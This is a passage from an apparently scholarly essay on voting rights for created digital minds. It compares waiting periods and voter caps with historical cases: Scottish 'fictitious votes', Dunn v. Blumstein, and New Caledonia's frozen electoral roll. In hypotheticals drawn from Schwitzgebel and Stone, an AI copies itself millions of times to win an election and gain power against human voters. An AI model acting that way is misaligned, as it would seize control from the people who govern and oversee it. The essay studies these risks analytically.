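1. He granted the use of the land to a friend, who was not the intended voter.
2. He surrendered the estate to the Crown and received a new charter for it.
3. He gave the intended voter an interest in the estate for life, subject to the friend's rights. The voter now held the bare superiority, which could be worth almost nothing.
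4. The friend gave the land back.

The landowner then had everything he had started with, plus a voter. Contemporaries called these votes "nominal and fictitious".

Each landowner could make only a limited number of votes, because each vote normally required land officially valued at £400 Scots a year. The Spectator, also in 1831, calculated that an estate valued at £4,000 Scots could produce ten votes. The report of 1788 includes tables for two counties that list how many votes each freeholder had made and how many more he could make. In effect, each landowner had a quota that grew with the value of his land. County electorates were also tiny. Elginshire had 77 voters in 1788, so a few large estates could supply a majority.

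Scotland also had a waiting period. A new voter could not join the roll until a year after he had taken formal possession of his qualification and registered it. Like the Durham Act, this rule stopped little besides votes made at the last minute.

### The trust oath

The law relied mainly on an oath. Under Queen Anne, Parliament let any elector demand that a suspected voter swear he did not hold his land in trust for somebody else. About twenty years later, Parliament replaced this with a more searching oath. The voter now swore that the estate was really his own, that neither he nor anyone acting for him had promised to give it back, and that his title was not "nominal or fictitious" or created so that he could vote. A voter who refused the oath came off the roll, and one who swore falsely could be punished for perjury.

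Landowners gave up trusts, which the oath could have stopped, and turned to life interests in bare superiorities, using the four steps above. At first people doubted whether a man with such an interest could safely swear the oath, but his title was legally valid and there was no written promise to find. He might still feel bound to vote as his patron wished, out of gratitude or the hope of a job, but the oath did not cover that. According to Adam, such voters soon took the oath routinely.

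In Elginshire, the oath did little to stop a determined patron. The History of Parliament's *Elginshire (Morayshire)* describes how Lord Fife began buying land and superiorities there and creating votes after the election of 1768. In 1772 his rivals, the Grants, demanded that everyone take the oath before the annual meeting of voters chose its chairman. Fife and his party refused. The Grants then held a separate meeting and struck all of Fife's voters off the roll, but the House of Lords decided for Fife on appeal, and his brother won the seat unopposed in 1774. By 1788, on Adam's account, nobody could demand the oath at an election until the meeting had chosen its chairman and clerk, so the suspect voters helped to choose them.

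A group of independent landowners, the Moray Association, complained to Parliament in 1783 that three-quarters of the voters on the Elginshire roll were nominal. Fife won the next election by 24 votes to 8. The Association then prosecuted some of his voters for perjury but failed to convict any. Fife eventually gave up the county because Henry Dundas, who managed Scottish politics for the government, negotiated a settlement that returned it to the Grants.

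### Questions about the patron

Shortly before the 1768 election, Scotland's highest civil court, the Court of Session, had tried something more promising. It ordered suspected voters to answer questions about how they had come by their votes. In one case, Adam reports, the voter had to say whether he had accepted the qualification only to create a vote, and whether he had paid anything for it or received any income from it. He also had to say whether the patron had covered the legal costs and kept the deeds, and whether he felt bound in conscience to give up his interest whenever the patron asked.

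The last question covers the loyalty that the oath missed. The court struck off voters who refused to answer, but the House of Lords reversed its decisions. For the next two decades most people believed the oath was the only test the law allowed, and the number of fictitious votes grew almost unchecked until 1784.

The House of Lords changed its position in 1790. Sir John Macpherson had a vote in Aberdeenshire through a life interest from the Duke of Gordon, and the Lords ordered him to answer questions about it. He had already left for India, but a few months later the Court of Session put similar questions to other Aberdeenshire voters and struck off those who refused to answer or answered badly. A 1791 decision in the online archive BAILII confirms that objectors could now use other evidence as well as the oath.

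Questioning worked better than the oath partly because silence had consequences for the voter and partly because the questions covered his whole relationship with the patron. It also gave honest voters a way to clear themselves. In a case of 1788, also in BAILII, the voters of Fife had turned away a Mr Lindsay, who had received his qualification from his elder brother. The court held that the low value of an estate did not by itself prove that the vote was a sham. Tests of a created mind's independence will face the same difficulty, since a relative's gift and a patron's sham transfer can look alike on paper.

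The Duke of Montrose's family lost a set of votes for a different reason. The duke's son divided the superiority over some land in Dumbartonshire into fourteen parts to make fourteen voters. But Sir James Colquhoun held the land as his vassal, and feudal law did not allow anyone to multiply a landholder's superiors without the landholder's consent. Colquhoun sued and won in 1781, and the Lords upheld the decision the next year. He did not need to prove anything about the voters' motives. The rule protected the electoral roll only by accident, though, and only where a landholder in Colquhoun's position was willing to sue.

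Adam notes that nominal votes came back in modified forms after the decision of 1790, and the courts were still hearing cases about them in 1813. The Spectator reported in 1831 that nearly all the votes in the Scottish counties were "paper votes", some with a clause that let the patron take the land back after the election. In a contest of 1818 between the Hamilton and Douglas families, agents had bought pieces of superiority worth as little as £10 Scots and combined them into whole votes.

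### What the Reform Act ended

In England, the Reform Act of 1832 stopped newly made honorary freemen from voting for members of Parliament. The committee of 1791 had done roughly the same in Carlisle. Both measures worked because they removed the corporations' power to make such voters, so nobody had to examine the voters one by one.

In Scotland, reform abolished the old county system and gave the vote to many more people. A speaker in an 1837 debate in Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, recalled the promise that fictitious qualifications "should never more be heard of". But according to an 1869 speech in Hansard's *motion for a return*, the Tories began making fictitious votes under the new rules in 1833, and some constituencies were still small enough to be overwhelmed by them. The speaker was attacking the other party, but he admitted that his own side had tried it too. The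 Act had closed the old loopholes, but the vote still depended on property, and people with property found new ones. Their size probably protected the larger constituencies, since a few dozen extra votes could decide an election among 77 voters but rarely one among thousands.

### Voters who already existed

A large electorate would give much less protection against created minds. Lonsdale had to find 1,400 living men, and Cumberland had a limited number of colliers, but a company that can copy a mind can keep producing new candidates for the vote.

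A patron's hold on his voters was also looser than a creator's might be. He relied on rents, jobs and favours, and he could check how people voted because they voted in public. The broadside of 1786 could list Christian's supporters by name. The secret ballot of 1872 let a tenant take his landlord's favours and still vote against him, but it would not loosen a creator's hold on a mind that had been given the opinions it votes on.

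The biggest difference is that the colliers had an earlier position to go back to, while a created mind that is refused a vote may have none, and may have no other electorate to join. The colliers existed before Lonsdale made them freemen, and when the committee of 1791 shut them out, they returned to the position of most other working men in Britain. They may well have had a just claim to a vote, but that claim did not depend on Lonsdale's scheme, and Parliament could meet it later by giving the vote to working men in general. A society that cancelled the votes of a whole class of created minds would have to decide what would become of them, which the committee did not have to do for the colliers.

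## Waiting periods before a created mind may vote

The one-year wait of 1763 did little more than stop last-minute votes. A wait between a mind's creation and its first vote could give a copy time to diverge from its original, give a new mind time to learn about the society it will help govern, make each manufactured vote more expensive, and give the existing electorate time to respond.

### What a wait could achieve

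Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Strange Intelligence*, a draft paper dated June, considers a waiting period as a defence against "Robo-Elon" and his million duplicates. Almost any wait would keep the duplicates from voting in the election he makes them for. But eighteen years seems excessive to Schwitzgebel for minds that are mature adults when they start running. Seven years, which he takes to be a typical wait for immigrants seeking citizenship, seems more moderate to him, though he thinks it could still produce "political chaos after a few election cycles".

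He also points out that Robo-Elon could make his duplicates the day before a census, which a waiting period for voting would not prevent. States get seats in the US House of Representatives according to their total population, so if the census counted the duplicates, minds too new to vote could still bring their state an extra seat, which its existing voters would fill.

People were already discussing waiting periods for copies in 2013, when the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford, asked readers of the forum LessWrong how democracy might work in a world of copied brain emulations. In the thread, *Ideas wanted*, someone suggested giving copies the vote after a moderate period, so that they would have diverged from their originals, and added that a required percentage of divergence would be too easy to cheat. A sceptic replied that creators could design emulations that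 don't diverge, and that evolutionary pressure would favour such emulations. The response was that a wait would at least stop people from copying themselves just before an election and merging again just after it.

How much the copies must diverge depends on how close the vote is. In the earlier example of the rich man's tax cut, suppose his million copies get the vote after seven years and nobody else has changed sides. The tax cut then passes unless about 300,000 of the copies have turned against it. Copies with separate jobs and friends might well diverge that much in seven years. But a creator who kept them in the same surroundings, hearing the same arguments, could probably slow the process. A newly designed mind has no original to diverge from, so it would have to outgrow its designer's intentions, and a designer can guard against that too.

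Even a very long wait may not help against a patient creator. In *Voting Rights and Reproductive Rights for Artificial Intelligences*, Stone imagines that American law treats self-aware AI systems as natural-born citizens, who can vote at eighteen and become president at thirty-five. A seventeen-year-old AI that wants to be president makes 250 million copies of itself. Eighteen years later, the AI is old enough to run and its copies are old enough to vote. The copies have diverged somewhat but still have similar personalities, and the AI wins even if every human votes against it. Stone acknowledges that rival AIs might multiply to stop it, but that would hardly restore human influence.

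A wait should at least raise the price of a vote, because the creator has to keep each mind running until it qualifies. If running costs stay constant, a seven-year wait costs seven times as much as the first year's upkeep. Shulman and Bostrom expect running costs to fall, which would weaken this effect. If they halved every year, seven years of upkeep would cost just under twice as much as the first year, and extending the wait to eighteen years would add less than 1% to the bill. Minds that work could also earn their own upkeep, and the wait might then cost their creator nothing.

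The most reliable benefit of a waiting period is advance notice. If the law requires creators to register every mind on the day it first runs, a seven-year wait lets the public know seven years ahead how many new voters are coming and who made them. Legislators could use that time to tax or limit the creation of minds, or to strengthen constitutional guarantees for the founding electorate. Whether seven years is enough depends on how fast the population of created minds is growing.

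### What a delay does to exponential growth

Suppose a country has 100 million human voters and one million created minds. The number of human voters stays the same, while the created minds double every year, as they would if each copied itself once a year and none were deleted. Without a waiting period, created voters would equal human voters in number after about 6.6 years.

If created minds must wait T years to vote, only those that already existed T years ago can vote today. The wait therefore delays the growth in created voters by T years, along with the date on which they equal human voters in number. Because the total number of created minds doubles every year, it grows by a factor of 2^T during each wait, so a share of 1 − 2^−T has no vote at any given time.

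| Wait | Created voters match human voters after | Created minds in existence by then | Share of them without a vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.6 years | 100 million | 0% |
| 7 years | 13.6 years | 12.8 billion | 99.2% |
| 18 years | 24.6 years | 26 trillion | 99.9996% |

A year after parity, created voters outnumber human voters two to one, whatever the length of the wait. The eighteen-year wait gives the humans eighteen more years in the majority, but at the end of it they are one group of voters in a country with 26 trillion inhabitants who had no say in its laws. (No country could house that many minds, so growth would have to slow down before then.)

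If fairness requires that at least half of all created minds have the vote, the waiting period can't be longer than the time their population takes to double. If the population doubles every year, the longest fair wait is one year, which delays parity from 6.6 years to 7.6. A longer wait would delay parity further, but it would leave most created minds without a vote for as long as the growth continued.

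Growth might also be faster than this. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 experts to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040, and to forecast how quickly the total welfare capacity of digital minds (their capacity to be benefited or harmed) would grow after that. The median forecasts were two years to match the capacity of a million humans, five years to match a billion and ten to match a trillion.

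If each digital mind had the capacity of one human, these forecasts would mean that the number of digital minds grows tenfold every year between the second year and the fifth, reaching 100 million after about four years. Under a seven-year wait, those 100 million would get the vote in year eleven. By then there would be more than a trillion digital minds, so fewer than one in ten thousand could vote.

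These forecasts are uncertain. Caviola and Saad say their sample probably overrepresents people who think digital minds are important, and a minority of respondents expected much slower growth, which raised the mean forecast for matching a billion humans to 89 years. Respondents also said that constraints such as shortages of computing power and energy could slow growth. But some expected a jump at the start, because the hardware used to train the first digital mind could then run thousands or millions of copies. If all of these copies started at about the same time, they would also get the vote at about the same time under a fixed waiting period.

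A waiting period works much better when created minds multiply slowly. If the original million grew by 2% a year, they would take 35 years to double and about 233 years to match the number of human voters. A seven-year wait would leave only 13% of them without a vote at any time, and an eighteen-year wait only 30%. The wait would still delay parity by exactly its own length, which hardly matters over two centuries. Most of its value would come from giving a legislature growth it could plan for, since the created population would grow by about 15% during a seven-year wait, compared with 128-fold under yearly doubling.

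Slow growth also makes it more plausible that newcomers learn something while they wait, because most of the people a new mind met would have been there long before it. If the number of created minds doubled every year, half of the created minds it met would be less than a year old.

The same is true of a single batch like Robo-Elon's million, provided nobody makes another. Seven years is a reasonable time to prepare for a million new voters who all think alike, and some of them may think differently by then.

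### Calendar years and subjective years

The law would also have to specify how to measure the seven years. Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds with humanlike abilities could probably run at least thousands of times faster than humans, given enough hardware. Bostrom and Shulman treat subjective time, the time a mind experiences, as proportional to the speed of computation. Even at a hundred times human speed, a mind would experience 700 years during a seven-year wait. If the law counted subjective years instead, the same mind would qualify in under 26 days, so a creator could make voters after the campaign had started.

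Slow minds have the opposite problem. Schwitzgebel suggests that an AI person who wanted many duplicates might save money by running them at a tenth or a hundredth of normal speed. At a hundredth, a waiting period of seven subjective years would last 700 calendar years, longer than most states have existed.

Whether to measure the wait in subjective or calendar time depends on its purpose. Divergence and learning depend on how much a mind has experienced, which favours subjective time. The price of a vote also favours subjective time. Shulman and Bostrom cite an argument by the economist Robin Hanson that doubling a mind's speed would require close to double the hardware, up to speeds well beyond human ones. Seven subjective years would therefore cost roughly the same whether they took seven calendar years or a month. But the electorate's time to respond depends on the calendar, because human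 voters and legislatures can't speed up.

If a seven-year waiting period counted only calendar time, a creator could make a million copies of himself, store them switched off, and start them when they qualified. Storage would presumably cost very little. The copies would have learned nothing, and they would vote as he would have seven years earlier. Excluding paused time would not be enough to stop him, since he could run the copies at a thousandth of normal speed.

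A law could close both gaps by requiring, for example, seven calendar years since registration and at least two subjective years of experience. A fast mind would still have to wait seven years, and a paused one would make no progress on the second condition until somebody ran it. This is probably the best version of the rule, but it has problems. A mind running at a hundredth of human speed would wait 200 years, perhaps because its creator had chosen that speed. Somebody would also have to check how long each mind had run, and the records would often belong to the creator, who might have the most to gain from falsifying them.

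The fast mind could also reasonably complain that it would live for 700 subjective years under laws it had no part in making, and that once admitted, it would wait 400 subjective years between elections held every four years. A participant in *Ideas wanted* asked whether an emulation running at ten times human speed should get ten times the voting power, since a government's four years in office would feel like forty to it. Someone replied that if emulations can convert money into speed, this would roughly mean giving more power to the rich.

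It is unclear whether a copy's inherited experience should count toward the waiting period. A copy of a fifty-year-old voter remembers some thirty years of elections. If those years count, the copy can vote on its first day and the waiting period gives no protection. If they don't, the copy has to wait as long as a mind that knows nothing about elections, even though it understands politics as well as its original does. It seems sensible to let inherited experience meet any education requirement but still have the copy live apart from its original for the full waiting period, so that the two have time to diverge.

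Making a copy wait to vote while the original keeps its vote assumes the law can tell which mind is the original. According to a comment in *Ideas wanted*, emulations have no such distinction, and before copying, an emulation has no reason to care about one successor more than the other. The law could require it to name in advance the successor that will keep the vote. A mind restored from a backup after an accident should not have to wait if the earlier version is no longer running, because the number of voters hasn't gone up.

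### Voting ages and residence rules

Human citizens in most countries wait eighteen years to vote because young children can't make political judgements. A created mind may be able to make them from the start, so imposing the same wait on it may not be equal treatment. Emma, the brain emulation in Bradley and Saad's example, has a mind like an ordinary adult's, so a voting age meant to track ability gives no reason to delay her vote.

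An eighteen-year wait might be about right for other created minds, such as the AI children Schwitzgebel imagines, who begin as infants and mature slowly while their parents care for them. But he also imagines a library of toddler-stage and adolescent-stage models from which parents could choose a starting point. If the wait depended on maturity, a creator in a hurry would start from the most mature model available.

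Residence rules for immigrants are a closer comparison, because they make competent adults wait. In *The integration of immigrants*, the political theorist Joseph Carens (2005) defends the principle that the longer immigrants have lived in a society, the stronger their claim to equal rights and eventually to full citizenship. In *Immigration and Citizenship*, an essay for BBVA OpenMind, he argues that people who settle in a country form ties there and have their choices shaped by its laws, and that at some point they pass a threshold and become members of the society. He also appeals to democratic legitimacy, applying the all-subjected principle to anyone old enough for independent agency.

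Both arguments count against an endless wait, but they support a finite one less than they seem to. Carens thinks adult immigrants have a less obvious claim to membership than their children do because they grew up elsewhere. In his scheme, a created mind that has run in one country since its first day looks more like a child born there, who should get citizenship at birth if she has a reasonable prospect of staying. A copy of a citizen even remembers growing up there. If a created mind is capable of independent agency from the beginning, the argument from legitimacy seems to imply that it should have a vote immediately.

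However, Carens is writing about immigrants, who can't be mass-produced as created minds can. He assumes that citizens with deep roots in a society are "always in the majority", and says they have a legitimate interest in keeping most of its established institutions. If the number of created minds doubles every year, these citizens lose their majority in less than seven years. A waiting period preserves their majority on the electoral roll for a while longer, but not in the population. The best reason to make a competent created mind wait is therefore how quickly others can follow it, which it may have done nothing to cause.

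Time is also an imperfect measure of membership. *The Ethics of Immigration Symposium* raises the case of an immigrant who moves to a cabin in rural Montana to avoid other people. Carens gives this recluse the same claim to citizenship as anyone else who has stayed as long, although membership is supposed to rest on social ties. A copy that has spent seven years switched off is a more extreme case, since it could not have formed any ties in that time. In *Basic Rights*, Bosniak welcomes Carens's attention to time but argues that short-term immigrants need protection too. That concern would apply to created minds that run for only a few weeks, since they would never build up a claim based on length of stay.

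American constitutional law makes it hard for states to impose long waits on new residents before they can vote. In Dunn v. Blumstein (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a Tennessee rule requiring voters to have lived in the state for a year and in the county for three months. Tennessee's reasons resemble those for making created minds wait. It wanted to prevent "colonization", in which outsiders pose as residents to swing an election, and to ensure voters knew and cared about local issues.

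The Court reasoned that the rule did little to stop colonization and mainly obstructed honest people, because someone willing to lie about living in Tennessee would just as readily lie about having lived there for a year. It thought thirty days gave officials ample time for their checks. It also found the rule too crude a test of knowledge, because the rule excluded newcomers who had studied the issues and admitted lifelong residents who had not. Finally, it held that a state may not exclude residents because of how they might vote.

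The argument about knowledge applies to created minds at least as strongly, since a fast one could need only an afternoon to read everything the candidates had published. The argument about colonization applies less well. The Court was dealing with impostors, whom officials can catch by checking addresses and car registrations. Robo-Elon's duplicates would be genuine residents and pass every check. Tennessee also had no reason to fear that one newcomer would turn into a million. And the Court relied partly on the right to move between states, which a newly created mind has not yet used.

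The European Convention on Nationality, a 1997 Council of Europe treaty, allows much longer waits but sets a ceiling. States that ratify it must make naturalisation possible for lawful long-term residents and may not require more than ten years of residence before they apply. The *Report on Electoral Law and Electoral Administration in Europe* notes that where only nationals can vote, a foreign resident's access to the vote depends on these rules. A ten-year ceiling for created minds would allow a seven-year wait but not an eighteen-year one.

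A ceiling on waiting periods doesn't stop a government from lengthening a shorter wait while people are serving it. In September 2026 the Irish government approved the drafting of a law that would raise the residence requirement for naturalisation to eight years, and people protested outside the parliament (The Irish Times, *‘Disappointed and shocked’*, 2026). The new requirement would apply retrospectively to migrants already living in Ireland, according to Burne's *Citizenship rules to tighten by end of this year* (2026).

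Created minds would be more exposed than migrants to having their wait extended. If their number doubled every year and the wait were seven years, then for every created mind that could vote, 127 would still be waiting. Human voters who anticipated their admission would be strongly tempted to extend the wait. A constitution could reduce this danger by fixing each mind's wait on the day of its creation, so that any extension applied only to minds created later.

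## New Caledonia: a frozen electoral roll against a residence rule

New Caledonia, a French territory in the south-west Pacific, shows that people can be permanently excluded from a vote while they are still serving the waiting period for it. In 1999 French law gave newcomers a vote in local elections after ten years' residence. In 2007, before anyone who had arrived since late 1998 could complete the ten years, France amended its constitution to freeze the electoral roll, so that they would never qualify. People have died in the dispute over reopening the roll.

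### Why the Kanak feared new arrivals

France colonised New Caledonia in 1853. The Kanak, a Melanesian people who have lived there for about 4,000 years, are now a minority. According to the complaint in the UN Human Rights Committee's *Ms. Marie-Hélène Gillot v. France* (2002), they made up 44% of a population of 197,000, and the Caldoches, who descend from European settlers, made up 30%. The rest included recent arrivals from mainland France, Polynesians and Asians. The complainants also said that supporters of independence, who are mainly Kanak, had always been in the minority. Each new voter from France was likely to make independence harder to win.

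This was a fear of being outnumbered, since nobody told the arrivals how to vote. But the French state chose some of them by posting civil servants to the islands, usually for less than three years. According to the complainants, earlier independence referendums in French territories had required three years' residence to keep such officials from voting.

Violence between supporters and opponents of independence began in 1984. Voters rejected independence in a 1987 referendum, and more deaths followed. A 1988 peace agreement reserved the next vote on the territory's future for people who had lived there for ten years.

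Ten years later, the French government, the main independence coalition (the FLNKS) and the main loyalist party, which wanted New Caledonia to stay French, signed the Nouméa Accord. It promised a gradual transfer of powers and, after about twenty years, up to three referendums on independence. In the meantime, three provincial assemblies and a Congress drawn from them would run most local affairs. Only "citizens" of New Caledonia could elect them, which in practice meant long-term residents and their adult children. Other French citizens living there could still vote for the president, the National Assembly, the European Parliament and their town council.

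### How a sliding rule became a frozen one

The 1999 law that put the Accord into effect gave the provincial vote to anyone who had lived in New Caledonia from 1988 to 1998. An "appended table" listed residents on the general electoral roll who did not yet qualify for the restricted one, and the law gave them the provincial vote once they had ten years' residence.

The law did not make clear which table it meant. If it meant a table to which officials kept adding new arrivals, anyone could qualify after ten years. If it meant the table from the referendum of 8 November 1998, nobody who arrived later could ever qualify. France's Constitutional Council chose the first reading in March 1999, allowing a "sliding" electorate with no cutoff date for settling in the territory, according to Gosselin's report for the National Assembly's law committee, *Rapport sur le projet de loi constitutionnelle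 relatif à la Nouvelle-Calédonie* (2026). The amendment of February 2007 imposed the second reading to preserve the political balance of the Accord until the independence referendums.

A nurse who arrived in October 1998 and joined the general roll in time for the referendum could vote from 2008 under either reading. If she had arrived in 1999, the sliding reading would have let her vote from 2009, but the frozen reading excluded her for life. By the time of the amendment, she would already have completed about eight of the ten years of residence required.

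The freeze also excluded people who had never moved. The children of 1998 voters could join the roll when they came of age, but their grandchildren could not unless they qualified in some other way. Voters' spouses who had arrived too late were also excluded. Eligibility therefore passed down only one generation, which made the roll stricter than a frozen franchise that admits all biological descendants. The roll kept growing by about 2% a year as children came of age, but it would eventually have run out of people. Naïma Moutchou, the minister for overseas territories, told deputies in May 2026 that neither the signatories of the Accord nor the drafters of the amendments had intended this gradual extinction, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 62* (2026).

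### What the two international rulings accepted

Both rulings came before the freeze. In the Gillot case, 21 French citizens living in New Caledonia objected to the restricted electorates for the 1998 referendum and the later referendums on independence. People with no other qualifying tie needed ten years' residence to vote in 1998 and twenty years' to vote in the later referendums. Two of the 21 had been born in New Caledonia but could not vote in 1998 because they had lived elsewhere in the preceding decade.

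The UN Human Rights Committee found no violation. It reasoned that the right to vote isn't absolute and that length of residence is an objective test that doesn't depend on ethnic origin. It thought a state could reasonably limit a vote on a territory's future to people with strong ties to the place. But it called the criteria reasonable only if France applied them "strictly and solely" to votes in a self-determination process. It also relied on the complainants' continued right to vote in all other elections.

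The Committee's reasoning depended mainly on the kind of vote, and it did not require the restriction to end by a certain date. However, when deciding whether the waits were excessive, it noted that 20 of the 21 complainants would be able to vote in the later referendums. Its reasoning gives little support to restricting ordinary elections, and it was not asked about a rule under which newcomers could never qualify.

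The European Court of Human Rights' *Py v. France* (2005) concerned ordinary elections. Bruno Py, a law lecturer, took a post in Nouméa in 1995, and officials refused to put him on the provincial roll in 1999. The French government argued that the right to free elections did not apply because New Caledonia's Congress was not really a legislature. The Court disagreed because Congress could pass laws with criminal penalties.

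The Court accepted that France could legitimately want to stop recent arrivals without strong ties from deciding local elections. But ten years was as long as two terms of Congress, and Py had to obey its laws throughout. The Court said that the requirement "might appear disproportionate". The judges still unanimously found no violation, because the European Convention on Human Rights allows for "local requirements" in overseas territories. New Caledonia was in transition towards self-determination, its system was "incomplete and provisional", and the ten-year rule had helped to calm a bloody conflict.

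The European ruling depended on the arrangement being temporary. It also approved a ten-year wait, which Py would have completed in 2005, the year of the judgment, if he had stayed. But the secretary of a local association for excluded voters told RNZ, New Zealand's public broadcaster, that the decision made a freeze possible. France froze the roll about two years later.

### The growth of the excluded group

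In Py's case the government had argued that the rule excluded only 7.5% of the electorate, most of whom did not mean to stay. Gosselin gives figures for every year since 1998, of which these are a selection:

| Year | Voters on the provincial roll | Registered voters left off it | Share left off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 104,078 | 8,868 | 7.9% |
| 2006 | 124,661 | 14,037 | 10.1% |
| 2007 | 126,829 | 18,957 | 13.0% |
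| 2017 | 160,362 | 28,419 | 15.1% |
| 2018 | 167,678 | 41,660 | 19.9% |
| 2025 | 181,728 | 38,318 | 17.4% |

These are shares of French citizens on the general roll, not of all residents. The share jumped in 2018 largely because a campaign automatically registered people before the first independence referendum, so the earlier figures probably understate how many people the rule excluded. The share had fallen by 2025, partly because people left the islands after the unrest of 2024.

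By 2021, the freeze had left the provincial roll about 8,000 voters smaller than the roll for the independence referendums, which had 185,004. The referendum roll was meant to be the stricter of the two, since it required twenty years' residence from newcomers, but it also admitted anyone born in New Caledonia whose life was centred there. Some young people could therefore vote on independence but not in provincial elections.

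### The bill of 2024 and the riots

In 2018, 56.7% of voters rejected independence, and in 2020, 53.3% did. The main independence parties called for a boycott of the third vote, held in December 2021 during the Covid pandemic. Turnout fell to 44%, and 96% of those who voted said no. The third vote formally ended the process that the freeze was supposed to protect, but the frozen roll remained in force.

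The Conseil d'État, which advises the French government on law, warned in December 2023 that the roll departed significantly from universal and equal suffrage. It pointed out that the roll excluded people born in the territory or who had lived there for decades. In January 2024 it saw a growing risk of conflict with France's international commitments.

That month the government introduced a constitutional bill to admit everyone on the general roll who had been born in New Caledonia or had lived there for ten years. It would have added about 25,800 voters, made up of some 12,440 natives of the territory and 13,400 long-term residents. If they had joined the frozen roll in 2024, the share of registered voters excluded from it would have fallen from 18.6% to about 7%, close to its 1998 level. When few people arrive, a sliding residence rule can therefore keep the excluded share fairly steady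 instead of letting it build up as a freeze does.

Riots broke out on 13 May 2024 while parliament was considering the bill. Fourteen people died and several hundred were injured. The riots destroyed or badly damaged about 800 businesses, and the territory's economy shrank by 13.5% that year. Both houses had passed the bill in identical terms, but President Macron suspended it on 12 June. The provincial elections due in May 2024 did not take place until June 2026.

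### From Bougival to the end of 2026

In July 2025 the local parties and the state signed an agreement at Bougival, near Paris, to create a State of New Caledonia within France, with its own nationality. It would have brought back a sliding rule in stages. The first provincial election under the agreement would have been open to people born in the territory and to those with fifteen years' residence. After that, the right to vote would have depended on New Caledonian nationality. Newcomers could have acquired this after ten years if they met conditions of integration, or after five if they had been married to or in a civil partnership with a New Caledonian for at least that long.

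The FLNKS later withdrew its support. It also refused to join the January 2026 talks on a supplementary agreement and rejected that agreement "unequivocally", as reported in PINA's *Pro-independence FLNKS ‘unequivocally’ reject latest agreement for New Caledonia* (2026). On 2 April the National Assembly rejected the constitutional bill that would have put both agreements into effect.

With an election due by 28 June, parliament settled for a smaller change that added only people born in New Caledonia to the roll. The Senate passed it by 304 votes to 20 but refused to add the spouses of existing voters. New Caledonia's Congress backed the law by 25 votes to 14, with 13 abstentions. The Constitutional Council upheld it on 28 May, according to Nouvelle-Calédonie La 1ère's *Élections provinciales 2026 en Nouvelle-Calédonie* (2026).

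The law added 10,519 people to the roll, according to *Provinciales : ces natifs qui votent pour la première fois* (2026) in the local newspaper Les Nouvelles calédoniennes. More than 4,000 of the natives who had been shut out held customary civil status, the separate legal status of many Kanak. So a rule meant to protect the Kanak from being outvoted had also kept thousands of them from voting.

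About 27,000 registered voters, or 12%, were still excluded from the June election. Afterwards the main loyalist alliance and a smaller party, Éveil océanien, set aside their differences over the territory's future status and agreed to govern together (Les Nouvelles calédoniennes, *Comment l’Éveil océanien et Les Loyalistes-Le Rassemblement ont trouvé un accord*, 2026). By September one pro-independence party regarded Bougival as over. Another, the Palika, called a congress for 4 to 6 December, partly to prepare for new talks on the territory's institutions, according to Les Nouvelles calédoniennes' *Un an après sa sortie du FLNKS, le Palika veut rassembler* (2026). As of early December 2026, the roll remains closed to people who moved to New Caledonia after 1998.

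### The case for each side

Supporters of independence see the restricted roll as part of an unfinished decolonisation, because without it citizens of the colonising country could move in, vote and decide the colonised people's future for them. The FLNKS defended the ten-year rule by arguing that people who had spent only a few months in the territory should not vote there. The roll was also one side of a bargain. Enbata's *Nouveaux rapports de force en Nouvelle-Calédonie* (2026), an article in a Basque nationalist weekly sympathetic to independence, accuses Macron of partly undoing the gains of the earlier peace agreements, and says that loyalist attacks on decolonisation led the FLNKS to harden its position.

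Small numbers also matter in such an evenly divided place. The 2020 referendum was decided by about 10,000 votes, fewer than the 13,400 long-term residents the 2024 bill would have added to the provincial roll. The fear of being outvoted therefore had some basis, although the referendum used a different roll and the new voters would not all have voted the same way.

Loyalists and their allies in Paris reply that the transition is over. Marie Lebec, a deputy from Macron's party, argued in May 2026 that a temporary compromise had become permanent and now added to the resentment it was meant to calm. Moutchou added that the longer the roll stayed frozen, the more some people might treat delay as a strategy. Loyalists can also point out that about 28,000 more people left the islands than arrived between 2014 and 2025, so the islands are not filling up with French settlers.

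The argument from decolonisation supports requiring strong ties, and perhaps a long wait, but it is hard to see how it justifies excluding someone who was born in Nouméa and has always lived there. The loyalist argument is strongest for people who have stayed for decades, and even the 2024 bill would have made newcomers wait ten years. The two sides could probably agree on a residence rule in principle, but the independence parties would have to give up an existing protection without getting a settlement on the territory's future in return.

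### How far the case applies to created minds

The timing of the freeze is the most worrying precedent. France amended its constitution to freeze the roll less than two years before the first of the later arrivals would have qualified. Fixing each created mind's wait in a constitution would therefore give less security than it seems to, because legislators can amend the constitution.

A cut-off date would also exclude created minds much faster than it excluded people in New Caledonia, where the share left off the roll took about twenty years to rise from 8% to 20%. If the number of created minds doubled every year, a rule admitting only those that existed on a given date would exclude 99.9% of them within ten years.

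The 2026 compromise would be difficult to copy for created minds. Birth in the territory indicated strong ties because parents rarely choose a birthplace to produce voters. A company, however, could start a million minds in any country, and they would all count as natives of that country.

The two rulings also give less support for excluding created minds than they might seem to. The migrants existed before they came to New Caledonia, and they could still vote in French national elections while they waited for a local vote. Py could go back to Nancy, where no such residence rule applied. A created mind may have no other electorate to return to. The UN Human Rights Committee would have had a much harder case if the complainants had been excluded from every election.

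Most human electorates would also lack the reason the Kanak had for closing the roll. The Kanak were a colonised people trying to decide their own future, and France, which had colonised them, controlled the borders. Humans who create minds and then refuse them a vote would be in a position closer to France's.

They would, however, face a threat that the Kanak did not, because a creator can add a million minds in a day. Tens of millions of French citizens could in theory have moved to the islands, but each would have needed a home and a living there, and no party could manufacture more of them. A ten-year wait is a reasonable defence against migration on that scale, but a much weaker one against the mass creation of minds.

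## Limits on how many voters one creator may add

If one creator makes a million new voters, a cap on how many each creator may add keeps most of them out of the electorate, while a waiting period delays their votes. How well a cap works depends mostly on whether the new voters may add voters of their own.

Lawmakers could limit how many voters each creator may add per year or in total. They could also let only the founding electorate add voters, or set a single limit for each lineage, meaning a founding voter and every copy and creation descended from that voter.

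### A limit for each year or each lifetime

Schwitzgebel considers letting each AI person divide only once a year. His limit applies to creation, but the arithmetic is the same for a limit on admission. If every voter, including the new ones, may add k voters a year, one founder's lineage has (1 + k)^t votes after t years. With k = 1, it has 1,024 votes after ten years, which is the thousandfold increase he warns about. With k = 2, it has 59,049 votes after ten years, and with k = 10, it has nearly 26 billion.

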